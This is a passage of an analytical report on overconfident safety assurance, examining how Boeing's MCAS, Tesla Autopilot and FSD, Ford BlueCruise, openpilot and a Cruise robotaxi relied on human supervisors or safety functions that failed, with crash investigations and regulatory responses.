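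In November 2012, a Boeing engineer reported by email on a simulated stabiliser runaway during a tight turn. One test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to stop the aircraft from flying too fast. The engineer asked whether "hazardous" was the right rating or whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and "step up to catastrophic".

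Boeing kept the lower rating. It recorded the test pilot's slow reaction in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The reaction shows that a professional test pilot could miss the assumed time by a wide margin, even without the distractions a bad sensor would bring. However, a single slow response in a rare manoeuvre does not establish how often airline pilots would fail in normal flight.

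### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The "major" rating relied on four assumptions about how pilots would respond, all of them consistent with FAA rules or guidance.

| Assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | Both crews trimmed against MCAS, but it kept activating |
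| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level |
| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy control forces | The Ethiopian captain trimmed away only part of the first movement, and the Lion Air crew only part of the last few |
| Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised | Neither crew began the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first movement, and the Ethiopian crew apparently reversed it later |

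Boeing also assumed that pilots would take four seconds to respond. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before correcting it, and usually allows one second for recognition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this test-flight instruction as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. On the accident flights, the first movements lasted 10 and nine seconds, long enough at that rate to move the stabiliser about two and a half degrees.

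The review team found no studies to support the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The three-second part of that figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), which the team cited, found that working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

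Boeing had made it even harder for pilots to recognise the problem. In March 2016 it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without overloading them with system details. That argument has some merit for a function that works unnoticed, but Boeing was relying on pilots to correct MCAS when it failed.

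### How the design outgrew its assessment

MCAS originally operated only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In test flights, the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS reaches 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, within the four seconds the pilot was assumed to need to react. It takes more than nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, so each second of delay after the fourth makes the situation worse.

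Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after the redesign, and Boeing concluded that it was still "major". It is unclear how demanding this check was. The NTSB records that Boeing's simulator work included MCAS moving the stabiliser to its maximum. AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian findings, reports that Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees available at low speed, or repeated activations. Both accounts can be true if Boeing tested the maximum movement before the redesign.

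The written safety assessment stopped at revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D and certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to redo the assessment when it added low speeds. Indonesia's investigators noted that the stabiliser could now move much further than the original assessment specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

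In its analysis of combined failures, Boeing considered only what it took to be the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one stops working and the other gives a false reading. That case was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it introduced the system. It never analysed the far more likely case of a false reading from one sensor while the other worked, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

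Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would trim the aircraft back to normal each time. But the movements add up if the pilots do not fully correct them. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without correction, the column became too heavy to move.

Some Boeing engineers had asked about these weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled to trim against MCAS, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer wrote that the matter was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a meeting that month, Boeing decided that a false sensor reading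 did not require a redesign, partly because the failure would also trigger other warnings, such as the stick shaker. However, these warnings would compete for the pilots' attention.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

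### Who approved the assessment

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than regulators can. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%.

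The safety assessments that covered MCAS were among the documents the FAA had at first reserved for its own approval. In December 2016 it accepted the assessment of the stabiliser system and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the assessment of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, but at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the 737 MAX two months later.

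Even an FAA engineer who read the documents would have struggled to understand MCAS. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and Boeing had spread the description of MCAS across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the assumptions behind it were in Boeing's internal documents. The assessment also arrived too late for the agency to influence the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" but that its information was too fragmented to show what MCAS could do.

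Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record the worry that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". The participants agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. Boeing has replied that its employees repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. The House Committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal the existence of MCAS, but criticises how the company presented it.

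The review team believed that the design of MCAS would probably have become safer if FAA specialists had been involved in certifying it, though the team did not object to delegation as such. That is plausible, since specialists look for problems like a single sensor with such authority. But the FAA did not always listen to its specialists. Its management overruled at least 18 FAA officials who objected to how Boeing had protected the same aircraft's rudder cable from engine debris.

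### Maintenance and crew actions

Boeing's design was one of several contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's final report lists nine and, according to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), concludes that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the others. The sensor came from a repair firm in Florida. Mechanics fitted it the day before the crash without detecting that it read 21 degrees too high, according to a timeline in a presentation published by SINTEF (2020). The crew did not declare an emergency or ask to return to Jakarta. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists inadequate pilot training among the major contributors.

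These criticisms are fair, and better maintenance would have prevented that crash. But they are a weak defence of the safety assessment, because a manufacturer has to assume that parts will sometimes fail and that crews will vary in skill. The second accident began with a different faulty sensor at a different airline, and its crew did use the cutout switches. In the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

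The "major" rating was therefore overconfident by the four conditions set out earlier. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly correct an MCAS failure. It never tested this assumption with the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, and the one very slow response in its tests was evidence against it. The assumption proved false on both flights and contributed to 346 deaths.

FAA rules allowed a manufacturer to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, without showing that they would. The four assumptions matched the agency's requirements and guidance, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. This compliance is Boeing's strongest defence and shifts part of the blame to the FAA, but it does not make the evidence any stronger.

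### Changes before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had by then changed MCAS in three ways:

- It compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
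- It can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column alone.

The FAA also required revised emergency checklists, a working alert for mismatched sensor readings, and simulator training that included an MCAS failure. The software changes matter most because they make a sensor fault survivable even if the pilots respond slowly.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same four assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and the agency was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar ones. In September 2019 the NTSB urged the FAA to have the manufacturers of all US-certified airliners re-examine any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time taking into account all the alarms that might sound at once.

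## Relying on a human to catch the system's errors

Boeing assumed that trained pilots would correct a misfiring MCAS within seconds. Companies that sell driver assistance expect more of ordinary drivers, who have less training. They assume that drivers will watch the road the whole time the car steers itself, notice when it is about to make a mistake and correct it in time. Because of this assumption, they treat errors that would otherwise be deadly as tolerable.

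### How a driver's reactions lower the safety requirement

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in cars, includes a rating for this assumption. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. Together the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the strictest design and testing.

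The table covers a fault that could kill someone in everyday driving. Its last column gives the calculated number of randomly chosen drivers who would all have to cope with the fault in a test to justify the rating with 95% confidence.

| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Integrity level | Test drivers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, difficult | Fewer than 90% | D | None, as the rating takes no credit |
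| C2, normal | At least 90% | C | 29 |
| C1, simple | At least 99% | B | 299 |

Moving from D to C allows hardware to cause the dangerous failure once in 10 million hours instead of once in 100 million. The standard's guidance requires less evidence than the table. For C2, 20 successes out of 20 count as a basic indication, but by the same arithmetic they show only that at least about 86% of drivers would cope. For C1, the guidance relies largely on expert judgement because a test would need so many people.

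Under the guidance, engineers also assume that the driver is fit to drive, trained and obeying the law, although they must consider foreseeable misuse. This works reasonably well for a steering fault in an ordinary car, whose driver is already holding the wheel and looking ahead, but much less well when the car has been steering itself for half an hour. To justify relying on the driver in that case, a manufacturer would need to test how ordinary owners, after weeks of use and with their phones in reach, respond to an error they did not expect.

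The driver assistance mostly worked as designed in the crashes below, so these crashes fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. But ISO 21448, like ISO 26262, lets developers take into account whether people can control a hazard, so developers need the same evidence about drivers under either standard.

### What happens to a supervisor's attention

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any fault the software missed. Over four half-hour sessions, those whose software was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable caught about 33% of the missed faults. Those whose software alternated between the two caught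 about 82%. In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and the volunteers caught nearly all the missed faults.

People can supervise a machine well for a while if they have nothing else to do, but a driver usually has a phone, a navigation screen or a passenger as a distraction. Better automation may also make drivers less attentive, which could cancel out the benefit of fewer errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 100, resulting in one crash per 100,000 miles. If an update cuts the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 10, the crash rate stays the same.

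Recent studies in real cars support this. Mueller and colleagues (2024), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings. Warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by 64% after the first week because the drivers had learned to respond in time, usually by nudging the wheel, not because they had become more attentive. The study was small and had no comparison system, but it shows that drivers can learn to meet a monitoring system's requirements without paying the attention it is meant to ensure.

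NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews field studies, which found that drivers look away for longer and handle their devices more when the car is steering. Owners of cars from three manufacturers told IIHS researchers that they thought such activities were safer with the system on than when driving manually. Having the driver and the car share the steering seems to help. The car then keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely, and the driver stays more engaged.

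### Three Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The NTSB investigated three crashes in which the driver died while using Autopilot.

| Crash | What Autopilot did | What the car recorded about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Did not detect a lorry crossing the highway, and drove under its trailer at 74 mph | Hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes with Autopilot on |
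| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Steered out of its lane into the paved area before an exit, sped up and hit a barrier at 71 mph | Hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but none of the last six |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Did not detect a lorry crossing the highway, and drove under its trailer at almost 70 mph | No hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds before impact |

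Autopilot judged attention by torque, the slight twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. This is the wrong measure, because drivers avoid hazards by looking for them. The Mountain View driver touched the wheel for more than half of the last minute before the crash, but the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Measuring torque also leads to false reminders. In the IIHS study, about half of the first reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. A driver who often gets false reminders has good reason to treat the rest as a nuisance.

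The two Florida crashes also happened on roads where Tesla's manual advised against using Autosteer. The manual recommended it for highways with entrance and exit ramps, where lorries do not cross, but the car let drivers switch it on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers prevent their systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to measure drivers' attention. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

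The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributed the Mountain View crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver's distraction and overreliance, and named Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor. In both Florida crashes, the NTSB also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way.

Whether Tesla was overconfident before the first crash is arguable. The research on complacency was more than 20 years old, but few people had used a system like Autopilot on public roads. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla could no longer use this lack of experience as a defence. It knew that a driver had ignored the road for most of a journey, on a type of road the system was not meant for, and had died under a lorry. Almost three years later, Tesla was still relying on drivers to watch the road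 and to use the system only on suitable roads, and another driver died in nearly the same way. The Delray Beach crash meets all four conditions for overconfident assurance.

### The recall and the inquiry into the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States and can press for recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. Krisher (2022) reported in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* that NHTSA moved to the final stage in June 2022, by which time it was looking at 16 such crashes.

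The agency reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. This is much stronger evidence than three accidents, but it doesn't show how often drivers fail to catch the system's errors, because nobody counts the errors they catch.

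In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from suitable highways, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Weatherbed reported in *Tesla's Autopilot is under investigation again following 'recall' software update* that updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, even though it was meant to guard against drivers' own inattention.

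NHTSA had published no conclusion by October 2025, when it opened another investigation, this time into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had been on sale for years. The agency cited reports of cars changing into an opposing lane with little notice, and is assessing whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond, which is a question of controllability.

### The Benavides verdict

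A jury has also considered how far a manufacturer may rely on the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. This argument had some merit, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

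On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported.

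Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, one of several parties that filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the judgment thrown out or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million on the figures above.

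The verdict divides legal responsibility and does not measure how well drivers supervise the system. But if it stands, manufacturers will find it harder to argue that a driver's negligence clears them of all liability.

### Whether watching the driver's eyes solves the problem

Ford's BlueCruise avoids both weaknesses the NTSB criticised in Autopilot. Its hands-free mode works only on highways Ford has approved and mapped in detail, and a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and killed three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered.

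Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was worried that the car would brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The cars had separate automatic emergency braking, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect that generation of the technology to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. At night on a fast road, the driver was in effect the only protection against hitting a stopped car.

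The San Antonio car was travelling at 74.7 mph, and its data show what the camera made of the driver's last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver was probably following directions to a charging station. The car covered about 167 metres in that time, and he looked at the road for only a fifth of it. The monitoring software nevertheless classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96% of a journey not watching the road without getting a warning.

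The Philadelphia driver was drunk and doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The software recorded that she was looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A camera image shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB put a person in the same position in an identical car and had him look at a phone there. The software consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, because the camera captured his eyes but not what was in front of them.

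Better rules for the camera already exist. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, requires the following for its top ratings:

- a warning after three seconds of looking away, instead of Ford's five
- a warning when short glances add up to 10 seconds in any 30, with a reset only after two full seconds of watching the road
- detection of a phone held at the top of the steering wheel

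The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have broken the second rule. It is less clear that another warning would have saved anyone, because a monitor's warnings do not always make drivers watch the road. He had already received two, 29 and eight seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen each time. The Philadelphia driver had received one 26 seconds before her crash.

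Ford had good reason to check whether a fifth of a second was long enough for a driver to notice a stationary vehicle. It knew that its cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, and researchers had shown by 2019 that the pattern of a driver's glances reveals more than the length of any single glance. Still, the comparison with Euro NCAP does not prove that Ford was careless when it designed the system, because the NTSB used a version of the rules from October 2025 and the cars were 2022 models.

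The NTSB credits Ford for restricting BlueCruise to certain roads and for monitoring drivers with a camera, which it considers better than relying on steering-wheel torque alone. It recommended that Ford count accumulated glances away from the road, detect phones and stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Ford had updated BlueCruise by the time the board met, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the new version, Shepardson reported. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, while NHTSA is still researching a standard.

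### openpilot and the five crashes

Some drivers add the automation themselves. The American company comma.ai sells a $999 device that sticks to the windscreen and plugs into the electronics of more than 300 car models. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers and, in many cars, controls the speed. A camera in the device checks the driver for distraction and drowsiness.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into about 30,000 of these devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and suspects that it did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead.

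It is too early to call this a failure of driver monitoring. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026), a Chinese trade article, notes that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and NHTSA has published nothing about where the drivers were looking. But if the system was driving, five drivers with a camera pointed at them failed to avoid a vehicle ahead, as had happened with BlueCruise.

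In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota appears to have been running FrogPilot, a version of comma.ai's openpilot modified by outsiders, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). Any evidence comma.ai has about how well drivers supervise its own software does not automatically apply to a version that someone else has changed.

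### The manufacturers' reply

All three companies say the driver is responsible. Tesla has repeatedly said that its system cannot drive itself and that people must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Fortune (2024). Comma.ai tells drivers they must be able to take over immediately. Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported.

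These replies have some merit. The drivers had agreed to supervise and did not, and one of them was drunk. No monitor will stop everyone who is determined to misuse a car, and a company cannot reasonably be liable for every person who ignores a clear instruction. Ford's statement is also accurate, but it concerns malfunctions, whereas a safety judgement that relies on the driver to catch errors depends on what drivers do. An instruction in a manual is not evidence that drivers will follow it, especially when the advertising encourages the opposite. Comma.ai promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention.

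Tesla also argues that assisted driving is far safer than driving without it, which would matter more than any single crash if true. In a 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. Even a sound comparison would not show whether drivers catch the system's errors. Driver assistance might reduce deaths overall by preventing many crashes caused by drifting out of a lane, even if drivers using it still failed to notice stopped vehicles that the car was about to hit.

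## Safety functions that misjudged the emergency

Besides relying on drivers to catch a system's errors, manufacturers build in safety functions, which should detect trouble and bring the vehicle to a safe state by warning the driver, braking or pulling over. Developers can then tolerate an imperfect main function, because the safety function only has to work on the rare occasions when the main one fails. This reasoning is sound if the two functions fail for different reasons, but in the two cases below they probably failed for the same reason.

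### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's main function overlooks one stopped vehicle in 1,000. A safety function should notice when the cameras see poorly and warn the driver, but it fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The car would be unprotected in 10 of every million encounters with stopped vehicles. If both functions used the same cameras, and low sun dazzled them in 1% of encounters, many of the failures would happen together, even if each function's overall failure rate stayed the same.

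| Conditions | Encounters | Main function fails | Safety function's failure rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10,000 | 500 | 1 in 2 | 250 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | About 253 |

The car is unprotected about 25 times as often as the multiplication suggested. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats both protections. The correct formula is:

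P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(safety function fails, if main has failed)

In the example, the last term is about one in four, not one in 100. A developer who tested each function separately would measure both rates correctly but still badly underestimate the danger.

### Tesla's cameras in low sun

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras to see the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla then developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to cars as a software update. The system was supposed to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver in time to respond.

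Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, a collision blocked the left lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, according to a police statement reported by KQED. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November.) A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and killed one of them, Johna Story, 71. The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving, and blinding sun had caused the earlier collision, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Carscoops reported that the Tesla's video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead.

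The earlier collision suggests that the glare affected people as well as cameras. If so, it may have blinded the driver and the cameras at the same time, and all three protections (the main function, the warning and the driver) shared a weakness. A warning does little for a driver who is already dazzled, so it has to come while there is still time to slow down.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in poor visibility, and by March 2026 the agency had identified nine. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each of these, Full Self-Driving had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as would be expected if both failures had a common cause.

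As with the Autopilot crashes, the reports leave out cases where the safety function worked, so they do not show how often it fails. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

Tesla began developing an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

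On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. The upgrade raises the possibility of a recall, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). In July NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. The agency asked for an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). On 6 August it gave Tesla more time to answer some of the questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), and the investigation remained open. Story's daughter had sued Tesla, which settled.

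It is too early to say whether Tesla's assurance was overconfident. Low sun is common, so Tesla had every reason to test for it, but NHTSA's findings do not cover which tests it ran before it dropped radar. The title of the internal document is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's engineers knew.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In the collision involving Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, a human-driven car struck the pedestrian first. She survived with severe injuries. This report includes the nonfatal case because a safety function made her injuries worse and the company published a detailed reconstruction.

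At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

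Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and released a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The table combines that analysis with the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which is based on the same material.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision, but the software does not consider one between them |
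| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software drops its track of her, though it still detects her intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
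| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, since the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people usually take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But the Cruise car then dragged her, and Exponent found that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

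### How the software misread the impact

Cruise's software used a separate function to decide what to do after a collision. Its response depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car was involved and how serious the injuries were likely to be. In this case, the software registered a side impact, so the car pulled over. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop.

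The function located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The pedestrian was lying low in front of the car, where its lidar could not detect most of her. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, and the function wrongly placed her at the car's side. The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the function treated every object as a vulnerable person unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large.

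The post-collision function therefore depended on the same tracking that had just failed to follow her into the car's lane. When software doesn't predict a collision, its tracking was often wrong, so that tracking was a poor basis for deciding whether the car could safely move.

A second error was also necessary. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a stopping place further on.

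Other sensors had picked up signs of what was happening. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman. This check had no information about a pedestrian, but it helped her because it used wheel sensors rather than the lidar.

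### Why pulling over counted as safe

The car was manoeuvring to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. According to Exponent, Cruise designed the manoeuvre to move the car away from active traffic after a triggering event, but the public version of Exponent's analysis omits Cruise's detailed justification. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gave the purpose as minimising safety risks "and other disruption". Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have influenced the design, though he has no direct evidence of this.

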